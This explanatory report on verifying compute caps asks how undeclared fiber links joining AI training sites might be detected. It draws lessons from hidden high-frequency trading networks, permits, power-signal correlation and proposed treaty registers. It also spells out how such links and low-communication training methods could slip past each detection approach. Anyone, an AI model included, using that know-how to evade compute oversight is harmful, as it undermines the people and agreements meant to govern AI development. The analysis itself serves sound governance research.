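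Carriers file new ownership information when they change hands. The FCC (2026) approved another transfer of control in July 2026, this time of Zayo itself. An analyst can learn from these filings who owns a carrier, but not necessarily who uses its cables.

### Permits for pieces of a trench

Digging a trench across several states also requires consent from whoever owns or controls the ground, including landowners, railroads, townships and road authorities. WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* cites company officials as saying that Spread had obtained permits to blast rock and dig. Nobody seems to have collected these permits, but recent paperwork for unrelated cables in Pennsylvania gives an idea of what such files contain.

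Gigapower's *Right-of-Way Occupancy Permit* (2025) covers 156 feet at a railroad crossing in Kingston and gives the street address and crossing number. Empire Access' *Permit*, for a 2025 project in Hanover Township, lists 5,804 feet of cable, the same length of 2-inch conduit, and 34 handholes, the small underground boxes where workers reach the cable. Its drawings are labeled "confidential/proprietary". A drawing in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's files shows a cable crossing a railroad near a walking trail, with the coordinates and the note "Proposed 432 Fiber".

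These documents give precise details, but each covers a very small area. Covering an 825-mile trench (4,356,000 feet) would take about 750 permits the size of Empire's, or about 28,000 the size of Gigapower's. Spread must have needed far fewer than 28,000, since one agreement with a road authority or railroad can cover many miles. But the documents would still be in many offices, filed under whatever company name the applicant used. An analyst would have to guess which township the trench enters next and ask whether that office keeps a file, whereas the next tower in a microwave network can be found by searching one database.

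A complete set would show where the trench runs, but not the endpoints and maximum data rates that radio licenses list. A trench may pass a data center without connecting to it, and a cable may hold strands for dozens of unrelated users. Spread's cable held about 400 strands.

Spread also mostly sold dark fiber, meaning strands without equipment attached. The customer installs the lasers and receivers at the two ends and can multiply a strand's capacity by replacing them, without digging or applying for anything. So a drawing that gives the number of strands, like the one for 432 fibers, doesn't show which strands are lit (in use), how much data they carry or who leases them.

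### A long trench is still a large project

Investigators can also notice a link from its construction, and laying a long cable takes much more physical work than attaching dishes to existing towers. Spread's crews closed roads and blasted through rock for more than a year. The cable also needs equipment huts, which Telecom Ramblings reports were 120 km apart, so there must be about ten between the ends. Spread could keep the purpose of the work secret, but people nearby could still see the construction. An investigator who drove along the trench and asked local people where it came from could probably have followed it in both directions.

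The cable is even easier to follow today. When Lewis rode along Route 45 in January, more than three years after construction, white poles with orange domes marked it every few hundred yards. He writes that an ambitious hiker could follow them to a building next to Nasdaq's data center, or west to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The owner gives up some secrecy to protect the cable from other people's digging, much as the holder of a radio license does to protect a radio link.

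A passerby can still learn less from the markers than from a tower. The women on the ride had passed the cable many times, but learned only from Lewis that it was for trading. On a mountain above the same stretch of road, Lewis found a microwave tower with the number 1215095 on its fence. He calls this an FCC license number, though it is probably the tower's registration number. He writes that a day of searching online would lead anyone to the company that had applied in July 2012 to use the tower. Themis Trading took up that search in *1215095* and published the tower's coordinates, which are in Potter Township.

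An owner can also leave a cable unmarked and accept the risk of damage. Schneier's *Secret Government Communications Cables Buried Around Washington, DC* quotes a news report about builders in Tysons Corner, Virginia, who hit an unmarked cable. Within moments, men in suits arrived in three black vehicles and said the line was theirs, but didn't say whom they worked for. The builder assumed it was the federal government, which presumably has more freedom than a private company to keep a cable off the maps.

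People would notice a new trench because of the size of the project, but many links don't need one. Spread dug its own because its customers would pay for a round trip 1.3 ms shorter than Verizon's best. A customer who didn't care about the 1.3 ms could have leased strands in one of the cables that already ran between the two cities, without lane closures, blasting permits or any work visible to the cyclists on Route 45.

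## What AI data centers send each other, and why it travels by fiber

Data centers that train one AI model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but a few extra milliseconds of delay barely affects the training. Trading firms send far less data but need it to arrive as quickly as possible.

### One value for every parameter

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the processors work through a batch of training data and calculate a gradient, a list with a small correction for every parameter. The simplest way to spread this work over several sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model. One step goes like this:

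1. Each site calculates a gradient from its share of the batch.
2. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Each site applies the average to its own copy, so all the copies stay identical.

Developers also split the model itself between processors, which requires more communication. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026) that engineers keep the heaviest of this traffic inside a single server, where connections are fastest. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it is the natural choice for training across distant sites.

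The exchange still has to be quick, because the next step can't start without the average. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, explains that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the other processors idle. Steps are also short: in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, plans a very large future run with slightly less than 5 seconds per step.

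A gradient has as many values as the model has parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per value, each site must send

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{TB} = 16\ \text{terabits}$$

With two sites, each sends 2 TB and receives 2 TB. In a ring of $N$ sites, each sends $2(N-1)/N$ times the size of the model, or 3.5 TB for eight sites. The last column below assumes 235,000 steps, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters.

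| Connection | Capacity | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading radio channel | 150 Mbps | 30 hours | 790 years |
| All fifteen routes of 2012 together | 3.4 Gbps | 78 minutes | 35 years |
| Optical fiber | 10 Tbps | 1.6 seconds | 4.4 days |

At 10 Tbps, training takes about a third longer if the processors wait 1.6 seconds after every 5-second step. Epoch AI's target of losing no more than 5 percent, or 0.25 seconds per step, would require 64 Tbps in this example. By its figures, a pair of fiber strands (one for each direction) carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, or 51.2 Tbps, so two pairs would be enough. The Spread Networks cable has about 200 pairs.

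### Fairwater and other linked sites

The best-documented example is Microsoft's network of Fairwater data centers. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the first two, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, which is nearly the distance from Aurora to the New Jersey exchanges. Microsoft says dedicated fiber connects them so they can work on one training job together.

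Microsoft doesn't give the capacity of this link, and its two descriptions of the fiber don't quite agree. *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 new fiber miles across the US in a year. Microsoft's other article describes 120,000 miles as the dedicated fiber in the AI network, some of which the company bought years ago and has now repurposed. Either figure is smaller than it sounds, because the industry usually counts every strand separately. By that measure, Spread's 825-mile cable has about 330,000 fiber miles.

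The public learned of the link from Microsoft's announcement on November 12, 2025. One hint had come that March, when Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted Dylan Patel, the founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. The announcement came before the Wisconsin site was complete. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), a Russian trade report, dates the site's official start to June 2026. Parts of the site may have run earlier, but the announcement, like a new radio license, doesn't show how much traffic the link carried at first.

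Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the company WhiteFibre runs a smaller system, with two data centers 83 km apart working as a single cluster. The link uses 12 strands of dark fiber from Zayo, which bought Spread Networks. With equipment of the kind Epoch AI assumes, these six pairs could carry about 307 Tbps, enough to exchange the 2 TB in a twentieth of a second. WhiteFibre publicized the link because it sells access to the cluster.

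Less is known about Google's links. Transformer reports that the company trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but not how many or how far apart. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* identified likely candidates, including three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away, and reported that Google was upgrading sites in the region with high-capacity fiber. So outsiders knew that a link had carried training traffic and where suitable sites were, but they could not be sure that Google had trained Gemini at those sites.

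Longer distances are also possible. According to Epoch AI, the chipmaker NVIDIA tested data parallelism between two data centers 1,000 km apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters.

### Why the route hardly matters

The 1.3 ms that Spread's trench saved is less than 0.03 percent of a 5-second training step. If two sites near Chicago and New Jersey sent their gradients through Los Angeles, the signal would travel about 6,700 km. At 5 µs per kilometer, that would take 34 ms instead of 6 ms and lengthen each step by about half a percent.

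Epoch AI's planned run has a similar margin. It connects 23 sites with 4,800 km of fiber. The delay is 24 ms, about a tenth of the quarter-second allowed for each exchange, and sending the data takes almost all the rest.

A three-site simulation in *GeoTrain* (2026) also suggests that capacity matters more than modest delays. The paper tests software that divides a model's layers between sites. With 10 Gbps between sites, the software used two sites at every delay from 0.1 to 10 ms, and also at 50 ms. With a 10 ms delay and low capacity, it put the whole model on one site. Splitting layers between sites is harder than data parallelism, because sites that hold different layers depend on each other several times within a step.

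A link between AI sites therefore doesn't have to run near the shortest path between them, so analysts can't use that path to narrow the search as they did for trading towers. The developer can lease fiber strands, or wavelengths on a single strand, in existing commercial cables, and doesn't need a spectrum license.

### Exchanging less often

The traffic in the example is large because the sites exchange a full gradient after every step. Researchers have found two main ways to reduce this traffic, and the two methods can be combined.

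One way to reduce traffic between sites is to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, and then the sites exchange only the total change in their parameters since the last exchange. They average these changes, update the shared model and continue training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, although their models were tiny by current standards.

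Plain DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes a looser form of averaging, describes this exchange as bandwidth-heavy and vulnerable to slow or failed sites. Google's newest version, presented in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), deals with both problems. It divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one per step while the processors keep working. A central program merges whatever has arrived, so no site has to wait for the others.

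*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a new training method, compares the bandwidth that the new method and conventional training need to keep processors busy 95 percent of the time. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 Gbps and the new method needed 0.84 Gbps. Communicating less often cut the requirement 60-fold, to 3.3 Gbps, and compressing each value from 16 bits to 4 cut it to 0.84 Gbps.

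The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, which is roughly what existing internet connections between data centers provide, according to the announcement. Training ran about as fast as with all the processors in one place, so the long distance added almost no time. It also ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same connections, but this comparison is less informative. It favors the method, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange more capacity beforehand.

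### Sending fewer bits

The other way is to compress each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried this on a 2-billion-parameter model. Its error on new text (the validation loss) rose by 0.09 percent with 4 bits per value, 32 percent with 2 bits, and 83 percent with 1 bit.

Covenant-72B went much further with a different kind of compression. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with volunteers who each had at least eight high-end processors and an ordinary internet connection. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each took 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

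$$\frac{64 \times (2 + 12)}{4{,}096} = 0.22\ \text{bits per parameter}$$

The paper calls this a compression of more than 146 times, which is correct if the uncompressed values have 32 bits. Compared with the 16-bit values in the trillion-parameter example, the compression is 73 times. Participants kept a record of the changes they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round, which is probably why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's test.

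The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against Llama 2's 84.3 percent. Llama 2 trained on almost twice as much text, but it dates from 2023. The method can therefore produce a decent large model, but these results don't show that it can match the best current ones.

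Some reported savings need a closer look. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), conventional training of a language model on two machines produced 200,000 GB of traffic, DiLoCo 94 GB, and the paper's own method 6.7 GB. This version of DiLoCo exchanged data every 128 steps, which should reduce traffic 128-fold, but the reported reduction is about 2,000-fold, so the conventional figure must include something else. Comparing DiLoCo with the paper's method is fairer because both communicated equally often. Each exchange in the paper's method was 14 times smaller.

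The minimum number of bits needed per value is still uncertain. Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber in *A Link Budget for Learning* and found that a very small model needed 5 bits per value and could miss 2 percent of the exchanges. A 70-million-parameter language model managed with 1 bit, but only early in training. Google's larger test makes 4 bits the safer assumption for simple compression. Reddy's figures also show that this takes little fiber. A single wavelength, one of the many colors of light in a strand, would carry a trillion values in 6.3 seconds at 5 bits per value, or in 19 seconds at 16 bits.

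### The trillion-parameter example again

If the exchange takes place while the processors keep working, the capacity that each site needs is

$$R = \frac{P \times b}{H \times T}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bits sent per parameter, $H$ the number of steps between exchanges and $T$ the length of a step. With two sites and 5-second steps, the example becomes:

| Settings | Data per exchange | At 150 Mbps | At 3.4 Gbps | At 10 Tbps | Capacity needed |
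|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (16 bits, every step) | 2 TB | 30 hours | 78 minutes | 1.6 s | 3,200 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (4 bits, every 24 steps) | 500 GB | 7.4 hours | 20 minutes | 0.4 s | 33 Gbps |
| Covenant-72B (0.22 bits, every 30 steps) | 27 GB | 24 minutes | 64 s | 0.02 s | 1.5 Gbps |

The formula is rough. For Google's 5-billion-parameter model at two data centers, it gives 0.83 Gbps, while the paper's simulation needed only 0.53 Gbps.

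**An ordinary 10 Gbps business connection would be enough with Covenant's settings.** Covenant's participants stopped computing during the exchange, so at this speed they would wait 22 seconds after every 150 seconds of work, which would lengthen training by about 15 percent. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites would have to exchange data every 80 steps instead of every 24. That is well within the 500 steps tried in 2023, but a far larger model might not tolerate such infrequent exchanges equally well. A home connection is too slow in either case, since even Covenant's 27 GB would take an hour at a typical upload speed of 60 Mbps.

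Licensed radio also looks less impractical than before. With Covenant's settings and 5-second steps, one 150 Mbps channel in each direction could support training a model of about 100 billion parameters, and the combined capacity of the fifteen trading routes would support more than two trillion. But radio's only advantage over fiber is lower latency, which training doesn't need. A developer with access to any fiber would have little reason to build towers and file for licenses, except perhaps to bridge a short gap where no cable exists.

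Some kinds of training need even less. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the model learns from the best ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and other sites can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training, according to Epoch AI. The main site sends out a new copy of the model from time to time and gets back mostly text. Sending an uncompressed copy of the trillion-parameter model takes 27 minutes at 10 Gbps.

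### The case for dedicated capacity

Epoch AI thinks leading companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford enough fiber to avoid accepting a worse model or untested software. Its planned run, for a model with 72 trillion parameters, needs 6 petabits per second (6,000 Tbps) between neighboring sites, or about 120 fiber pairs. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, which together is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

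Low-communication methods also need more capacity as models grow. A larger model has more data to exchange, and its developer normally uses more processors, which shortens each step. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a model $n$ times as large needs about $n^{1.7}$ times the capacity, so a model ten times as large needs about 50 times as much. The 5-second step in the table is therefore a favorable assumption for a small connection, and a developer with more processors would need more than 1.5 Gbps.

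In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4, a leading model of that year. Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, still roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token (a short piece of text). Pluralis-8B was smaller still, with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues trained it in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

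Part of this gap exists because projects that recruit volunteers struggle to collect enough processors, which is a separate problem from bandwidth. The owner of two large AI sites already has the processors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reserves the term "distributed" for this case, in which one organization coordinates distant sites. A lawful company would compare a small connection with dedicated fiber on cost and quality, but an owner who wants to get around a per-site compute cap may accept a worse result to keep the link inconspicuous.

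The loss in quality may be tolerable with only a few sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting total computing power by a factor of 1.5. Eight sites at the cap would then match 5.3 sites' worth of ordinary training, still far more than the cap allows. Two sites should lose less. Results vary, however. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, the version of DiLoCo tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) produced worse models than conventional training. Their own models matched conventional ones at up to 9 billion parameters, and they attribute the difference to how well each team made the method work. The trillion-parameter example is over 100 times larger than their 9-billion-parameter models and 14 times larger than Covenant-72B.

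## Which of these methods would find an undeclared link between AI sites

Under a per-site compute cap, the most likely problem for an inspector is knowing where two AI sites are but not whether a secret link joins them, because each site is lawful on its own and its operator has no reason to hide it. The link would probably use leased fibers in an existing cable, so there would be no new trench to notice. Each method that exposed the trading networks depended on some condition, and many of those conditions would not hold for a link like this.

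### Searching outward from known sites

The search around Aurora worked because analysts knew where a competitive link had to start and could search the FCC's database for every license within 10 km of that point. For AI sites, the starting points are increasingly public. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then uses commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. One of the main clues is the cooling equipment around the buildings or on their roofs, which TechSpot reports is visible from orbit. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, was last updated on November 23, 2026.

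This work also involves combining records from different jurisdictions. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers found that xAI powered its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. An analyst who read only Tennessee's permits would have missed the turbines.

Coverage is good for very large sites and poor for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had looked only for large facilities. They say satellites can reliably detect facilities only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. One image classifier found every facility above that size in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling.

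Once analysts know a site, they have no database in which to look up its fiber links. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator, but it notes that they "may or may not be networked together". So the best public map of AI sites doesn't show whether even neighboring buildings are linked.

An outsider might find permits for the short new cable that connects a new site to the nearest existing route. But every data center needs such a cable to serve its customers, so the permits aren't evidence of a link to a second AI site. An inspector with a right of entry can learn much more by counting all the cables where they leave the building, seeing which strands have equipment attached, and asking where each one goes.

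### Joining partial records

Radio licenses were easy to join because each one gives both ends of a hop, and the next hop starts at the same tower. The closest equivalent for fiber is a map of long-distance cables in the United States by Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*. They built it in four steps:

1. Start with nine network providers whose published maps show exactly where their cables run.
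2. Check these routes against public records, such as rights-of-way, environmental studies and lease agreements.
3. Add eleven providers whose maps show only which cities they connect, and provisionally place each connection along the nearest road or railroad.
4. Return to the public records to correct these guesses.

For Sprint's connection between Los Angeles and San Francisco, for example, they searched the web for the two city names along with "fiber iru at&t sprint". (An IRU is a long-term right to use someone else's fiber.) The search led to an agency filing that showed Sprint sharing the route with AT&T and several other carriers.

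The finished map has 273 cities and 2,411 links in 542 conduits. Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), which used the map, had no conduit path for 31 of the links it studied. These were 6 percent of the links but 33 percent of the total distance.

The method depends on carriers that publish maps because they want customers. A developer that leases fiber strands for its own use has no reason to publish anything. The average conduit on the map also holds more than four links, so knowing where a conduit runs doesn't reveal who uses it. The map could show that a cable route exists between two AI sites, but such a route probably exists between most pairs of large sites in the country.

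Durairajan and colleagues also used traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes through, to estimate which conduits carry the most internet traffic. Traceroute wouldn't help find a private link, because outsiders' messages never travel over it.

### Dates and company names

License dates showed when New Line Networks grew and when National Tower disappeared, because the FCC has to approve each new transmitter. Building a new AI site also leaves dated evidence, in permits and satellite images, but leasing a fiber strand or installing faster lasers usually doesn't. At best, an outsider might see news of a large contract, such as Microsoft's fiber deals, and the report of those deals didn't say which sites they would connect.

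Tracing front companies is more promising. It worked for radio because companies that hid their owners still had to give contact details and true tower locations in the same public files. Permits for AI sites can contain similar clues, and chip ownership is fairly well documented. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

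Knowing who owns each site reduces the number of pairs to check. Suppose there are 100 AI sites, which form 4,950 possible pairs. If ten developers own ten sites each, only 450 of those pairs have a common owner. An inspector who discovers that two companies are fronts for one developer can add the pairs between their sites to the list. But fiber leases are private contracts, so tracing owners can only suggest where to look.

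### Visits, neighbors and insiders

A visitor to a radio tower can count its dishes and see roughly where they point. The markers along a cable route may show who owns the cable, but not who leases strands in it. For cables, a site visit therefore requires access to the building. Laumonier and Van Valzah mostly worked without such access.

Complaints exposed trading towers because neighbors could see them and rivals stood to lose money. Data centers draw complaints too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists concerns about noise, water, land and electricity costs in countries from Ireland to New Zealand. These disputes may help analysts find a site, but neighbors wouldn't notice a leased fiber strand connecting it to another. A rival that respects the cap would have a motive to report cheating, as Virtu had in Mahwah. It might suspect cheating if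 a competitor released a surprisingly capable model, but it couldn't see the link.

Insiders who know what a link is for are better witnesses than the workers who lay the cable. Spread Networks could keep its purpose from 2,000 construction workers because they didn't need to know it to dig a trench, but engineers who set up a training run across two sites know why the sites are linked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but caution that their success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A link between two large sites needs few people, while a network of many small ones needs technicians, electricians and internet providers in many places.

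### Matching power use at two sites

The trading data showed that fast links were in use even when nobody knew their routes. Joint training could in principle leave a similar trace in electricity use:

| | Trading between Aurora and New Jersey | Joint training at two AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The E-mini price changes | Processors pause to exchange results |
| Matching event | Orders for SPY change milliseconds later | Processors at the other site pause at nearly the same time |
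| Record | Time-stamped exchange messages | Power readings at meters or substations |
| Who has it | Anyone with the exchanges' data | Utilities, grid operators and inspectors with access |
| Natural experiment | Rain interrupts the radio link | A cable fails or one site stops computing |

Mughees and colleagues write that a facility's power can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds when training pauses for an exchange or to save its progress. In conventional training, both sites wait for the exchange, so they should pause at the same time.

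Seeing them requires frequent power readings. Grid operators' control systems can record power once a second, which is fast enough for the 5-second steps in the earlier example. But most US commercial customers have smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour. A 15-minute reading would average 180 such steps, so the individual steps wouldn't be visible.

Long records should help rule out coincidence. If two unconnected sites use steps of 5.0 and 5.1 seconds, their pauses may line up for a minute, but after an hour the first will have completed 720 steps and the second about 706. Two sites that stay in phase for a whole day almost certainly share something, though it may not be a training run.

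Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, come closest to testing the idea. They wanted to warn grid operators when several data centers change their demand together, which strains the grid. (SCADA is the control system that collects the readings.) They simulated 800 seconds of operation at three sites of 200 to 250 megawatts and analyzed it like this:

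1. Subtract each site's average over the past 30 seconds, so that only fast changes remain.
2. Calculate how closely the sites' changes match over a moving 30-second window.
3. Calculate what share of all the variation a single common pattern can explain. They call this the Synchronization Index.
4. Add up how far the index exceeds its normal level, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

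If each pair of $N$ sites has the same correlation $\rho$, the index is

$$\text{SI} = \frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}$$

The score is 0.33 for three independent sites and 1 for three perfectly correlated ones. In the simulation, the median score was already about 0.52 in normal periods, equivalent to a correlation of 0.27, because the sites had similar 20-second cooling cycles.

The method flagged 52 percent of the windows that contained a synchronized episode and 20.8 percent of those that didn't. It detected five of the 13 episodes. The eight it missed lasted 3 to 8 seconds.

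Even these modest results are little evidence that the method would find a secret link. Chaudhary and colleagues labeled a window as synchronized if any two sites had a correlation above 0.6 in it, so the test mostly compares two summaries of the same correlations. All three simulated sites also shared one scheduling system, so the false alarms came from quiet moments at connected sites, and the test never included unrelated sites. No published study seems to have tried the method on real sites, some known to be training together and others known not to be.

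### Other reasons for sites to move together

Unconnected sites can still have correlated power use. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes besides shared work: similar weather, which makes cooling systems respond alike, and electrical disturbances that spread through the grid. Both are strongest among sites in the same region, so a match between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be stronger evidence of a link than a match within Northern Virginia.

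In an extreme example, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026 led data centers there to move demand to their backup systems in two quick stages. Mughees and colleagues estimate the total at about 3.9 gigawatts. An automatic search for matching patterns would have flagged many of these sites. But their computers could keep running on backup power, so a drop in grid power doesn't always mean that computing has paused.

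Grid sensors can sometimes identify a single site. Dominion Energy, the local utility, traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second to one campus among several on the same substations. The oscillation probably came from the campus's power equipment, not its training schedule. But Mughees and colleagues say operators generally can't tell which of several neighboring facilities contributes most to a disturbance.

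The signal can also disappear. Batteries and other storage smooth a site's power demand, but developers have good reasons to install them, so an inspector couldn't treat smooth power use as suspicious. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation named AI training, along with electric arc furnaces, as a type of load especially likely to set off oscillations in the grid. The newer training methods also weaken the signal. With Decoupled DiLoCo, no site waits for the others, so there may be no common pause to find.

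The best evidence that traders were using radio came from rain, which interrupted their links, and an interruption might also be the best test for AI sites. If a cable fails and power demand drops at two distant sites within the same few seconds, the sites were probably working together. An inspector could also ask one site to stop computing for a minute and watch the other. In conventional training, the second site would run out of work within about one training step. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it would fail against Decoupled DiLoCo for the reason given earlier.

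Power data has a better record of finding hidden sites than hidden links. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. The utility used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering local lines with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The method works because stolen electricity creates a gap between two meter readings, whereas data leaving through an unmonitored fiber creates no such gap in measurements taken elsewhere.

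### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if undeclared links are rare. The following figures are invented. Suppose that two of 1,000 fiber projects are undeclared links between AI sites, and that a screening method flags 90 percent of such links and 5 percent of everything else:

- real links flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- innocent projects flagged: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
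- total: about 52 flags, of which 3.5 percent are real

Real targets made up a much larger share of the candidates in the search around Aurora, where nine of the 57 licensees near the exchange had complete routes on paper. The same hypothetical method would have flagged, on average, 8.1 of those nine and 2.4 of the other 48, so 77 percent of its flags would have been right. An analyst could then have checked each flagged licensee from a desk by following its licenses to New Jersey.

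The simulation by Chaudhary and colleagues has the same problem in a milder form. Synchronized windows made up 13 percent of the record. The reported rates imply about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones, so only 28 percent of the flagged windows were actually synchronized.

A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same invented rates, it would leave about 1.6 real links and 2.5 innocent projects. Two tests that both use power readings wouldn't meet that condition, because the same heat wave could cause errors in both.

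**A flag is therefore weak evidence of a violation but a good reason for a visit.** To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two links through random visits, inspectors would have to check about 776 of the 1,000 projects. If they visited only the projects that the screening method flagged, about 52 visits would give them a 99 percent chance, provided that a visit always settles the question and the method's misses are independent. Fifty visits a year is a small program compared with the roughly 30,000 annual inspections that Parshall reports for OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. An outsider with no right of entry could not make the visits and would have only a list of 52 suspected projects.

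Random visits work better against a large network. Parshall estimates that if a developer hid about 130 small groups of chips among 235,000 possible host buildings, fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years. A link between two sites gives them far fewer chances than 130 groups do.

### What proposed agreements say about links

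Parshall distinguishes completeness, which means accounting for every relevant chip, from correctness, which means checking that the known chips do what their owner declared. An undeclared link between two declared sites would pass a completeness check, because no chip is missing. Finding it would require checking what the sites are doing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed rule. The treaty would allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. As Parshall explains, the draft treats chips as one cluster if a connection of more than 25 gigabits per second joins them. Under this definition, chips at two sites joined by such a connection count as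 one cluster, however far apart the sites are. Parshall points out that nobody can enforce the limit when the equipment is sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency. The methods proposed for finding hidden computing capacity include satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, signals intelligence and whistleblowers. None of the methods listed is a search for links between sites, although signals intelligence could include one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recognizes that a developer could split a training run among several smaller data centers. It calls limits on the connections between chips promising but says they have "numerous drawbacks".

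Other proposals would check a site's computing work instead of looking for the link. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors that measure power use, so that inspectors can compare a site's activity with its declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and a time for all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The owner would later have to show that the declared work explains this traffic. If this worked, the owner could not pass off recorded traffic with a secret training partner as declared work. But the method assumes that all traffic passes the recorder, so someone would still have to check the building for a cable that bypasses it.

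Monitoring the public internet looks less promising. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers or intelligence agencies could search directly for joint training, but warns that capable adversaries might evade the providers. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) thinks bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring would probably be ineffective, because some joint training needs only ordinary internet connections. Rahman puts more trust in chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections.

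### A register of high-capacity links

Since the main thing missing for fiber is a searchable record, an agreement could create one. Operators of AI sites would have to register every high-capacity connection that leaves a site, much as a radio operator has to license every hop. A useful entry would contain:

- the sites at both ends, even if the connection passes through other buildings on the way
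- the number of strands or the leased capacity
- the owner of the cable and the company that uses the connection
- the dates on which service starts, changes and ends

The register would let inspectors use several of the methods that worked for radio. They could search by site, join connections end to end and see when they changed. If carriers also had to file, inspectors could compare the two sets of entries, and hiding a leased link would require the carrier to lie too.

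A register would also make a violation easier to prove. If an inspector found an unregistered cable, the missing entry would itself be a violation, so the inspector wouldn't have to show that the cable carried training data, which is hard if the data is encrypted. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement could define a country's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, even if nobody proves what the country was hiding.

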